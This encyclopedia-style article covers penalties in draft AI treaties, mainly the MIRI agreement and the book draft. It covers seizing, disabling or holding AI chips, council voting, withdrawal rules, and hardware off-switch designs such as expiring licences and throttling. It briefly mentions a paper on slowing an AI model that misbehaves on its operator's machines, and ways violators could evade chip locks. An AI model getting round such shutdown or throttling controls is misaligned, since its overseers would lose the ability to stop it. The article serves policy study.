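# Seizure, disabling or custody of AI chips as a penalty for breaking a treaty

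## AI chips, treaty breaches and the three measures

Seizure, disabling and custody of AI chips are penalties that some proposed treaties on artificial intelligence would allow against a party that breaks them. These treaties would halt or cap the training of the most capable AI systems, mainly by controlling hardware. If a government or company secretly assembled a large stock of AI chips, the other parties could demand the chips, switch them off, or place them under outside supervision. Two drafts from 2025 provide for at least some of these measures. One accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other, the MIRI agreement, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that wants to stop the development of AI systems smarter than humans.

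### Why the drafts regulate chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for training or running AI models. Training adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a model, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Because chips differ in power, computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one equals the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

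The MIRI agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP. These limits are low, because the ban would start at less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI completed before March 2023. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 such models.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, and a well-run training job might get 40% of that. At this rate, one chip would need almost 80 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 16 chips would need about five years, and 10,000 chips about three days. Anyone who wants to pass that threshold in a reasonable time therefore has to gather hundreds or thousands of expensive chips, which a treaty body can count.

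The other ingredients are much harder to count, because code and data can be copied freely and researchers carry their knowledge with them. Chips have a narrow supply chain: Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give this as one reason to track chips rather than search for secret data centres. They also think that covert data centres may be difficult to detect, and that better methods of distributed training will let many sites work together as one.

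Distributed training also makes chips harder to control. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could split a forbidden run among sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small facilities. Better algorithms are a slower problem. They reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, so a limit that was safe when the parties signed could become too generous. The MIRI agreement tries to deal with this by letting its technical body revise the thresholds and by restricting some research outright, but these steps may not keep pace. Controlling chips looks like the most workable way to control AI development, but it is indirect, and the penalties discussed below share that weakness.

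Both drafts require the holder of a covered chip cluster, defined as a set of chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, to declare it and accept monitoring. MIRI estimates that this much hardware cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025 and compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Households and most small businesses would fall below the threshold.

Suppose inspectors find a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, 625 times the threshold, on the territory of a treaty party. At the same price per chip, the hardware would have cost a little over $300 million, which is a lot for a smuggler but well within the means of a large technology company or a state. The chips may belong to the government, a local firm, or a foreign investor who did not know what the tenant was doing with them. Who should take the chips away, and on what terms, depends a good deal on which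 of these is true.

### Duties and penalties

The drafts would place heavy demands on chip owners who have done nothing wrong. Under the MIRI agreement, every party would have to gather its covered chip clusters into monitored facilities that are few and accessible enough for inspectors to watch. Each party would also have to let the Coalition Technical Body, which would do most of the monitoring, track sales and transfers of chips. Owners could scrap old hardware only under supervision.

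These duties bind every party all the time, but a penalty requires a finding of breach, which is a formal decision that a party has violated the treaty. Once the agreement's governing council has confirmed a violation, it might order extra monitoring, restrict the party's AI activities, require it to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The council could also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which are coercive steps by states that can include cyber and military attack as a last resort.

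Measures taken without a breach can look identical in practice to penalties for one. If inspectors cannot verify what the chips in a declared facility are doing, the facility must shut down, even if nobody has found a breach. A state that leaves the agreement must give 12 months' notice, and during that year the treaty bodies may take steps to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. The state could presumably lose chips as a result, even though the treaty allows it to leave.

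The hidden cluster of 10,000 chips puts the party in breach before anyone has trained anything on it, because nobody declared the chips. Moving them into a monitored facility would only bring the party into compliance, and the owner could still use them there for permitted work. A penalty has to go further, for instance by taking the chips permanently or imposing a shutdown that law-abiding owners do not face. The distinction between restoring compliance and imposing a penalty also matters financially, since a court may treat an owner who loses property under a general rule quite differently from one who loses it because of an offence.

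### Seizure, disabling and custody

Seizure means taking physical possession of chips without the holder's free consent. Relinquishment is a milder measure in which the holder hands the chips over because a treaty body has required it. In practice, the line between the two depends on what the holder expects to happen if it refuses.

Disabling makes chips unusable, temporarily or permanently, without moving them. A crew can do this on site by cutting the power and sealing the racks, or by destroying the boards. It may also be possible to do it remotely, through an off-switch built into the chip that shuts it down on command or when a required authorisation is missing.

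Custody means holding chips under outside control without necessarily changing who owns them. The chips might be kept in a locked hall in the violator's own country, with foreign inspectors monitoring the entrance, or in a warehouse in a neutral state.

| | Seizure | Disabling | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Slow: a crew must enter, disconnect, pack and ship | Almost immediate with a working off-switch; otherwise a crew must reach the site | Slow to set up, then open-ended |
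| **Reversibility** | Good while the chips stay intact | Depends on the method: an authorisation can return, a wrecked board cannot | Good: the custodian can release the chips |
| **Physical access** | Necessary | Unnecessary with a working off-switch | Necessary for as long as custody lasts |
| **Violator's cooperation** | Necessary unless someone uses force | Little, if the off-switch resists tampering | Continuous if the chips stay in the violator's country; less if they go abroad |
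| **Effect on ownership** | Possession changes at once; legal title changes only if the law provides for it | None: the owner keeps chips that do not work | Usually none: the owner keeps title and loses control |

Speed may be the most important row in the table. The MIRI agreement gives a party five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation, but the hidden cluster could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. A penalty that requires an inquiry, then a vote, then physical removal of the chips will often come after the run has finished. Only a remote off-switch seems fast enough to interrupt it. However, the off-switch has to be in the chip before the breach, and anyone building a secret cluster has a strong incentive to find chips without one or to remove it.

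The measures can also be combined. Seizure leads either to custody or to dismantlement, the verified destruction of banned equipment or its irreversible conversion to another use. Disabling could come first, to prevent use of the chips while governments debate the other measures. For the 10,000 chips, a plausible order would be to disable them remotely if possible, send inspectors to seal the building, and decide later whether to return the hardware, send it abroad or destroy it.

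Long custody is only partly reversible, because AI chips lose value quickly as better ones reach the market. An owner who gets a cluster back in perfect condition after four years has probably still lost most of what it was worth, so a long custody can cost the owner nearly as much as confiscation.

### What survives the loss of the chips

None of these measures undoes the breach if the training has already succeeded. A trained model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A violator who expects an inspection can copy the files in advance and send them anywhere.

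Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have 1,280 gigabytes, enough to load that trillion-weight model and serve a small number of users. Both drafts exempt a cluster of exactly 16 H100-equivalents from declaration. The owner of the hidden cluster could lose all 10,000 chips and keep using the forbidden model on a separate cluster of that size, which inspectors have no right to see.

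Scher and Thiergart identify the same difficulty in verification. Monitoring how people use a model requires knowing about every copy, which they consider hard, and they suggest security strong enough to keep the weights from leaving a closely watched data centre. That might work for a declared facility, but the violator controls the security at a secret one until it is discovered, and by then the copies may be elsewhere.

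Taking the chips still stops the violator from using them to train a larger successor or to improve the existing model with further large runs. It also limits use, since 16 chips can do only a tiny fraction of the work of 10,000, and a model that can serve only a handful of people is less dangerous in most respects than one that can run as many thousands of simultaneous copies. Taking the chips in the middle of a training run may prevent the model from being finished, although developers routinely save partial versions and could resume from one of these on other hardware. The penalty is therefore much less valuable once a dangerous model is complete.

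### The absence of a treaty

No AI treaty with a penalty of this kind is in force. The MIRI agreement starts with a council of the United States and China, so relations between the two governments are a fair guide to how far away such a treaty is. MIRI does not expect them to adopt its draft without preliminary steps. It imagines that officials would first set up secure channels and disclose some information about their most capable systems, and only then negotiate verifiable limits on training.

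In September 2026 the United States and China held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington that week, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The passages from the official American and Chinese statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", but they set no limit on training and do not mention chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought these results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

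Trump and Xi's November meeting in Shenzhen achieved little more. Before it, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump has also declared that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

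The Taiwanese news site udn reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. In December the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post. At the Hong Kong forum that the article covers, Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and argued that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry.

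## What draft AI treaties say about taking chips away

Both 2025 drafts are detailed enough to trace a penalty from the first complaint to the loss of the chips. The book draft is online as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The MIRI agreement appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The two have the same 15 articles and share much of their wording, but they differ on who makes the decisions. The book draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council that votes by majority. The MIRI agreement starts with a council of two, the United States and China, and both have to agree.

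The drafters say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law. They offer their numbers as best guesses. They also leave many details to annexes that negotiators would have to write, so some of the gaps described below are deliberate.

### From complaint to penalty

If one party learns about the hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents on another party's territory, it notifies the accused government, the council and the Director-General, who heads the technical staff. The accused government then has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. This procedure is in Article XI, which is almost identical in both drafts, and is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days for a similar reply. Scher and colleagues chose five because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five may be too long.

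If the explanation is unconvincing, the complaining government can ask the council for a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The host must let them in within 24 hours of the council's call. During those hours, officials from other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This should keep most of the hardware in place, because 10,000 chips would fill more than a thousand servers, but would not stop anyone from sending model files over a network.

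The accused state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspection team, although the technical body keeps lists of approved inspectors, presumably to avoid disputes when a team arrives. Each party can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit. A government that hid chips in 30 buildings could therefore use up the year's quota before inspectors had visited every building.

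Article X also provides a faster route. A party with credible information about dangerous AI activities can request a challenge inspection without waiting for an explanation, and the council can also act on reports from its own information division. If the council approved a request on the same day, inspectors could enter the hidden cluster a day later. The ordinary complaint procedure would take about six days if the accused government used all the time allowed.

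These deadlines apply only to the accused government. The council has no time limit for approving an inspection, finding a violation or choosing a penalty. A possible exception is the book draft, which says its council should seek consensus on matters of substance for 24 hours and then vote, but this sentence appears among the rules for changing technical thresholds and may apply only to those. The drafts also set no deadline for a party to hand over its chips after an order.

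### What the council can order

Once the council has found a violation, Article XI lets it require "relinquishment of AI hardware". Both drafts define AI hardware to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling as well as chips, so an order could cover all the equipment in a building.

Neither draft limits how much hardware the council can demand. For the hidden cluster, it might demand only the 10,000 undeclared chips, or also chips that the same party had properly declared elsewhere. Protective Actions have to be necessary and proportionate, but Article XI contains no such condition for the council's own penalties. This freedom could be useful against a government that hides its chips well and would otherwise lose only the few that inspectors find. It could also make the penalty hard for governments to accept in advance.

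The council addresses its order to the state, so if a company owns the cluster, the government must obtain the chips under domestic law before handing them over. Both drafts require parties to create penalties for people and organisations that carry out restricted AI research, but neither requires a law that lets the government confiscate undeclared chips. A party could therefore accept the order in good faith and then be stopped by its own courts from taking the chips.

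Under Article IV, one consequence of a breach does not depend on the council. A party that discovers a training run above the limit must report and stop it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. This should work reasonably well against a company that breaks the rules without its government's knowledge, but it is of little use when the government itself is running the cluster.

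Article V sets rules for the supervised scrapping of chips. Broken or surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies that they are gone. The party must use an approved method and get a destruction certificate, as well as permission before anyone salvages or resells parts. These rules apply to everyone, not just violators, but they would make a penalty easier to enforce. A government could not avoid an order to give up its chips by claiming to have already destroyed them. If the council wanted the chips destroyed, the certificate would give other parties some assurance that nobody had kept them for later use.

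### Whether an accused power could block its own penalty

Under the book draft, no accused state could block a penalty alone. The council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members that the parties elect for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and the permanent five lack the veto they hold in the Security Council. No article requires an accused member to abstain, so it could apparently vote in its own case.

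A challenge inspection needs a majority of the council, which means eight of its 15 members. The draft is less clear about how many votes a finding of violation needs. It requires "a majority", with a quorum of two-thirds of the council, which could mean eight votes or as few as six if only ten members are present.

Under the MIRI agreement, the United States or China could block a penalty against itself. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the two-member council, and no article requires an accused member to step aside. The accused country could therefore refuse to approve the inspection, reject the finding of violation or object to the penalty. The draft does not define "proactive", so a finding of violation could arguably count as a reaction and fall outside this rule. But the draft contains no other voting rule for such findings, and even a majority vote would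 require both members to agree.

| | Book draft | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Council** | Five permanent and ten elected members | The United States and China at first; others may join |
| **Approving a challenge inspection** | Majority | Consensus |
| **Finding a violation and ordering a penalty** | Majority, with at least ten members taking part | Consensus |
| **Accused council member** | Can vote, but the others can outvote it | Can block the decision |
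| **Regular budget** | Contributions from all parties | Contributions from council members |

The same rule would let either the United States or China shield an ally, because both would have to support a penalty if the hidden cluster were in a third state. The council may invite selected parties to join its discussions, but they would have no vote. Adding members would not solve the problem, because each new member could also block penalties.

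The MIRI agreement lists remote deactivation as a possible verification method, which would let the council disable chips when it cannot verify compliance. The book draft allows control mechanisms on the chip but does not mention remote deactivation. Because the MIRI council acts by consensus, China or the United States could block the shutdown of its own chips. The council could delegate the decision to the technical body in advance, but each member would keep a veto over what that body decides. An accused country would then have to veto the shutdown openly, which might at least give the other government some information.

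Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that it reflects how power is distributed. They consider American and Chinese participation essential, and they think a small council can revise the rules faster. They also expect other states with large armies or economies to join only if the agreement suits their interests.

This reasoning is plausible, since neither the United States nor China seems likely to sign a treaty that would let eight other governments order it to surrender its AI hardware. But it means the MIRI council could not punish either country without that country's consent, and these are the two countries most able to train a dangerous model. If one of them broke the treaty, the agreement would have to rely on what the other did on its own.

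### Protective Actions

Article XII allows any party to take a Protective Action if there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty's main restrictions, or is about to. The target can be a state or a private group, inside or outside the treaty. Permitted measures include cyber sabotage, the interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. The council can recommend a Protective Action, but a party can act without its recommendation.

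The acting state's action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in urgent cases, the state should first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it promises to stop. It must limit harm to civilians where practical and may not use the action as a pretext for conquest, regime change or resource extraction.

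It is unclear whether an idle cluster would justify all this. Under Article II, parties must assume that unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a forbidden run on the 10,000 hidden chips would meet the test almost automatically. If nobody has trained anything yet, the acting state also needs evidence that someone plans to use the cluster to develop superintelligence. A worried rival would probably treat the secrecy as evidence. The owner might say the chips were for something else, and neither draft provides for anyone to settle the dispute before the action begins.

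A Protective Action must end "without delay" if the treaty body certifies that the dangerous activities have stopped, the acting state decides that the threat has abated, or there is a "verified surrender or destruction" of the chip clusters or other relevant assets. A violator can therefore stop an attack by giving up its hardware. The drafts do not specify who receives the surrendered chips or who verifies that the violator has surrendered all of them. The second omission could be serious, because a violator with three secret clusters might surrender only one.

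In addition to those three grounds, the book draft provides that the action will stop once "AIAI" verifies that the threat is gone, but no article defines AIAI. The term is probably left over from an earlier name for the agency.

Other parties agree not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocations or to retaliate for them. That promise would not bind a country outside the treaty, and it does not settle whether states can lawfully agree to such uses of force.

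Arms control agreements often leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues give two reasons for stating it openly. First, they regard deterrence as central to the agreement and think it works better when every government knows what it risks by building superintelligence. They especially want to deter leaders who wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them, since fear of the technology itself would not stop these leaders. Second, they argue that a treaty that mentions force can also limit it, for example by requiring a public statement, setting conditions for stopping and banning annexation.

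They point out that states have used coercion against weapons programmes anyway. Their examples include UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed many of its uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. In their view, no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security. The short deadlines in Article XI are meant to persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they act.

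The argument about deterrence is fairly strong, at least for governments that believe the threat, but the argument about limits depends on who enforces them. Both councils review every Protective Action and can penalise a state whose action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. In the book draft, a majority could penalise even a permanent member. Under the MIRI agreement, a state on the council could block a finding against itself. If the United States destroyed a Chinese data centre on weak evidence, China could not obtain a ruling against it without American consent, and the United States would have needed Chinese consent for a ruling against China before the attack. The written limits would then mainly give other governments a standard for judging the attack.

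The threat of force also affects seemingly administrative rules, such as the requirement to gather chips in declared facilities. Scher and colleagues note that this also makes the chips easier to destroy if a party keeps violating the agreement. They chose not to require that the facilities be far from cities, partly because they expect that a data centre could usually be shut down without much collateral damage. A government that complies with the consolidation rules therefore gives the other parties a list of targets, which may be one of the harder parts of the agreement to win support for.

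### Leaving the treaty

The most specific rules on removing chips apply to states that decide to leave. Under Article XV, a party may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording that both drafts take from older arms treaties. During the 12-month notice period, it must move all its covered chip clusters out of its territory into approved outside control or make them permanently inoperable. It must do the same with other assets that could help it build superintelligence, such as advanced chip-making equipment.

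A state that leaves the treaty may therefore lose far more than the council would take from a violator that stays. The government with the hidden cluster might lose only 10,000 chips if it stayed and accepted a penalty. If it left, it would have to give up every covered cluster, including those it had declared and used lawfully, and the machines for making more chips. This prevents a violator from avoiding a penalty simply by leaving.

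The rule follows from Article I, which lets only parties own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. A state therefore loses access to such chips when it stops being a party. It can still face Protective Actions after that if there is credible evidence that it is working on superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go further than any they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty one year, but neither makes a departing state dispose of its equipment in this way. They also acknowledge that a departing state may ignore the rule. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions. A government that has decided to race for superintelligence would probably keep its chips and use them throughout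 the 12 months.

The council's voting rule creates another difficulty. In the book draft, the agency approves who takes control of the chips. In the MIRI agreement, the Executive Council does, and the United States or China would presumably keep its seat until its withdrawal notice expired, so it could reject every proposed destination for its own chips. On paper, it would then have to make them permanently inoperable, but the other power would again have no way to enforce that through the council. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, including mutual kill switches and hosting chips in third countries, but leave them out of their draft.

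### Other proposals

Proposals for treaty limits on training predate these penalties. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed to ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure as in the later drafts, and to regulate those above 10²¹ FLOP. States would report large concentrations of advanced hardware and accept procedures that could reveal secret facilities. The proposal's articles on obligations, enforcement and disputes do not provide for taking or disabling chips after a breach.

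Miotti's draft treaty relies on each state to enforce the ban at home. Every party must prepare and regularly test an emergency plan to detect and halt dangerous development, for example by stopping a training run before it crosses the threshold or immediately afterwards. Parties must also report suspected violators to the UN Security Council. They promise to negotiate over an international agency whose main purpose would be to ensure enforcement, but the draft leaves its powers to be decided later. States settle disputes with each other through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

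If a private company owned the cluster, it might be enough for the local government to send its own police, who have the legal authority and local knowledge that foreign inspectors lack. If the government owned the cluster, other states could complain, negotiate and appeal to the Security Council, where an accused permanent member has a veto. The relinquishment orders and Protective Actions of 2025 are meant to deal with government-owned clusters.

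Miotti's treaty is stricter in that it bans possessing and using AI systems above the threshold, as well as developing them. A violator that had lost its chips would therefore still be in breach if it kept the finished model. The penalties in the 2025 drafts refer to hardware, and neither draft explicitly requires a violator to delete a model or hand it over. Scher and colleagues say their framework concentrates on preventing training, and that controlling the use of a dangerous model would require more invasive measures. Their council could restrict the violator's AI activities, which might include running the model, but it would have trouble checking whether the violator complied.

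In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (November 2026), Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited.

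If they are right about the incentives, neither government gains by cheating, so a penalty matters less. Scher and colleagues also think that both sides would lose a race to superintelligence. But they expect that governments may misjudge this, or fear that a rival has, and that this fear could be enough to start a race. So they think that even governments with a shared interest in restraint need inspections and the threat of a penalty.

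### What the drafts leave open

The drafts do not specify who would collect the chips. After a relinquishment order, the violator's own officials might do the work while foreign inspectors watch, as Article V provides when parties first gather their chips into declared facilities. If the violator refuses, the council has no staff of its own to collect them. It can call for sanctions or recommend a Protective Action, but a state would then have to volunteer to act. A military raid may also lack the technicians and time needed to disconnect 10,000 chips without damaging them.

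Their destination is just as unclear. Only the withdrawal clause mentions one, and its term, "approved control", could mean a warehouse run by the treaty body, a friendly country's data centre or a rival's military base. For ordinary transfers, parties must give the technical body 14 days' notice, and the governments at both ends must coordinate with it on routing, custody and receipt. In an emergency, parties can move chips first and report afterwards. These rules would help to track a seized cluster in transit, but they don't specify where it should go. The destination is politically sensitive because chips that leave one country's control can add to another's computing capacity.

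Neither draft provides for the return of the chips. A relinquishment order has no fixed duration, so the council could treat it as permanent or as lasting only until the violator proves that it has changed course. Protective Actions must end, but the attacking state has no duty to return what it took. The ban on using these actions as a pretext for resource extraction might discourage a state from seizing chips for its own use, but it would be harder to apply to a state that seized them for a good reason and then kept them.

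Neither draft requires the violator, or anyone else, to pay for collecting, transporting, storing and destroying the chips. If the technical body did the work, its regular budget would presumably cover the cost. All parties would then share it under the book draft, while the United States and China would pay under the MIRI agreement, even if the chips had been taken from one of them. Scher and colleagues discuss buying chips or compensating owners who bring them into monitored facilities, but not what an owner should receive after a penalty.

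That omission matters most for people who had no part in the breach. A foreign investor who leased out the 10,000 chips without knowing about the forbidden training could lose all of them. Under Article XI, only member states can raise a complaint, so the investor would have to persuade one of them to take up the case.

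## Engineering designs for disabling chips remotely

The MIRI agreement would let its council disable chips remotely but leaves the engineering to others. Most designs for doing this exist only on paper, and they vary a good deal in how well they would work against a violator who has hidden the chips and disconnected them from the internet.

### Stop commands and expiring licences

In the simplest design, an authority sends a digitally signed stop command over the network, and the chip halts when it receives it. This is fast and doesn't affect other users, but it works only if the command reaches the chip. The operator of the hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have little reason to connect it to the internet, since a training run needs only electricity, data and links between the chips, all of which can be supplied without an internet connection. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches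 for AI Compute*, notes that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, disconnected chips in an unknown place.

An expiring licence, by contrast, is a small signed file that the chip needs in order to run. When the licence expires, the chip stops, so the authority can disable it by issuing no more licences. Disconnecting the chip from the network no longer helps a violator, because it also cuts off the supply of new licences. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, like the handle that a train driver has to keep pressed.

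*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that detecting hidden capacity becomes intractable as the facility needed for a given AI capability shrinks. A licensing authority, however, could disable hidden chips without finding them. It would only have to notice, for example during a random inspection, that certain chips were missing from their registered locations, and then refuse to renew their licences.

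The drawback is that honest owners' chips would also stop if they lost contact with the authority for too long. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. But a week-long licence issued just before the breach would let the hidden cluster complete two forbidden three-day runs, while a one-day licence would stop the first run about a third of the way through. A treaty with a lower limit on training would need shorter licences, which would make ordinary network failures more damaging.

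### Licences in firmware

Two reports from early 2024 proposed licences of this kind for AI chips, mainly to help enforce American export controls. Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and Kulp and colleagues wrote the other for the research institute RAND. The idea became known as offline licensing. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, then worked out a minimal version that would run in firmware, the basic software that a chip loads when it starts. It has five steps:

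1. The chip checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware, which blocks altered versions.
2. The firmware looks for an unused licence. A valid one names that particular chip, has a higher number than any licence used before, and carries the regulator's digital signature.
3. If there is one, the firmware records it as used and credits the chip with an allowance, measured in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor.
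4. The allowance falls as the chip works.
5. At zero, the chip halts and does no further computation until the owner supplies another licence.

Petrie's example licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs at a little under two billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about six days, again long enough for the forbidden run. The regulator could grant fewer cycles each time, but recording each licence securely may use up some of the chip's one-time memory, and Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits are free. With 100 bits and a working life of five years, the average licence would have to last about 18 days. He suggests instead that the chip generate a new request, containing a random number, whenever it needs authorisation. The chip then needs no permanent record of old licences, so the regulator can make new ones as short as it likes.

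A government planning a breach could also save up licences. Petrie suggests that the regulator should issue more only after seeing proof that the owner has used the old ones. The chip would supply this proof in a signed report on its state.

Firmware is easier to change than circuitry, which helps both defenders and attackers. If the manufacturer signs and releases one flawed version, chips that never update can keep running it indefinitely. Petrie thinks licensing would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into some graphics cards in 2021, because the firmware would not have to distinguish between kinds of work. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since Nvidia soon released a test driver that accidentally lifted the limit on one of those cards.

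A firmware lock can also respond to events other than an expired licence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes chips that deactivate or limit themselves after an unauthorised move or signs of tampering. It presents these features as a supplement to export controls, meant to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, and does not claim they would be perfectly secure. Even an imperfect lock could be useful to a treaty. If it failed on one chip in 20, the hidden cluster would have 500 working chips, and the three-day run would take about two months, which is probably enough time for the complaint, the inspection and perhaps the vote.

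### Off-switches in the circuits

Petrie's 2025 design moves the licence check from firmware into the chip's circuits. It would spread thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, each doing a minor but essential job, such as routing data. Every block generates its own random number, the authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature before adding to its allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's calculations fail.

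Having so many blocks means an attacker would need to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks in the main design store no secret key that someone could extract. Petrie also recommends mixing several kinds of block, so that one unexpected weakness does not defeat them all.

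Petrie's main goal is to stop a well-funded private group, with perhaps $1 billion, from secretly unlocking more than 10,000 chips. He treats a state with physical access to the chips as a harder case. A treaty would usually face this harder case, and the state might also help to design or manufacture the chips. He proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. A review by the think tank CNAS, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), warns that commercial versions of such features are not usually meant to resist a well-resourced attacker who holds the hardware. Petrie built no prototype, so his claims about resistance rest on analysis alone.

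The allowance in each block starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so even a brief power cut would erase any remaining allowance. A state that could cut the electricity to a hidden site would therefore not have to wait for the licences to expire. A law-abiding data centre would also need new licences before it could restart after a blackout.

Renewal requires each chip to send out roughly ten kilobytes. The total for the whole hidden cluster is about 100 megabytes, small enough to carry on a memory stick. Petrie acknowledges that owners of isolated data centres may still worry that other data could leave with it.

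Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a related project by Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, would try to tell forbidden work from permitted work. It pairs each AI chip with a secure processor. Scher and Thiergart say this processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, help to check them against the owner's declared work, and control which other chips it connects to. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. A working FlexHEG device might detect a forbidden run itself and stop only that run, whereas an ordinary off-switch requires someone to discover the breach first. The device would have to be very hard to fool.

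### Slowing chips and cutting off customers

A penalty could also leave the chips running but make them less useful for training. Large training runs depend on fast links because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. The RAND paper discusses a limit on these links, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version that would keep traffic outside an approved group of chips below one gigabyte per second. By comparison, an H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with its neighbours in the same server.

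Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and a very low-bandwidth connection to the outside. That connection could carry answers to users but would be too slow for the groups to train together efficiently. Inspectors could probably set this up on existing equipment with minor changes, but they would need physical access, so the approach suits declared facilities and hardware already in custody better than a hidden cluster.

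Link limits may also become less effective. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to ten billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. A treaty that relied on link limits would therefore have to keep lowering them. The paper also found no published analysis of which limit would stop frontier training but still allow legitimate scientific computing.

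*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and would disrupt other work on the same system. It proposes hardware that slows AI work by adjustable amounts. The paper is mainly about an AI model that misbehaves on its own operator's machines, but an adjustable limit would also let a treaty council match the penalty to the breach, for instance by halving a party's computing speed until it admitted inspectors.

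If the violator rents its chips, the cloud operator can close the account or stop the job without any special hardware. In a large data centre, the operator can also cut the power to every chip from one point. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026) stresses that whoever controls a shutdown mechanism need not be the system's owner or developer, and that broader shutdowns cause more collateral damage. In the hidden-cluster case, an innocent investor who had leased out the building and its chips could perhaps lock out the tenant within minutes of learning of the forbidden run. These methods fail if the operator is complicit in the breach.

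### How long it would take

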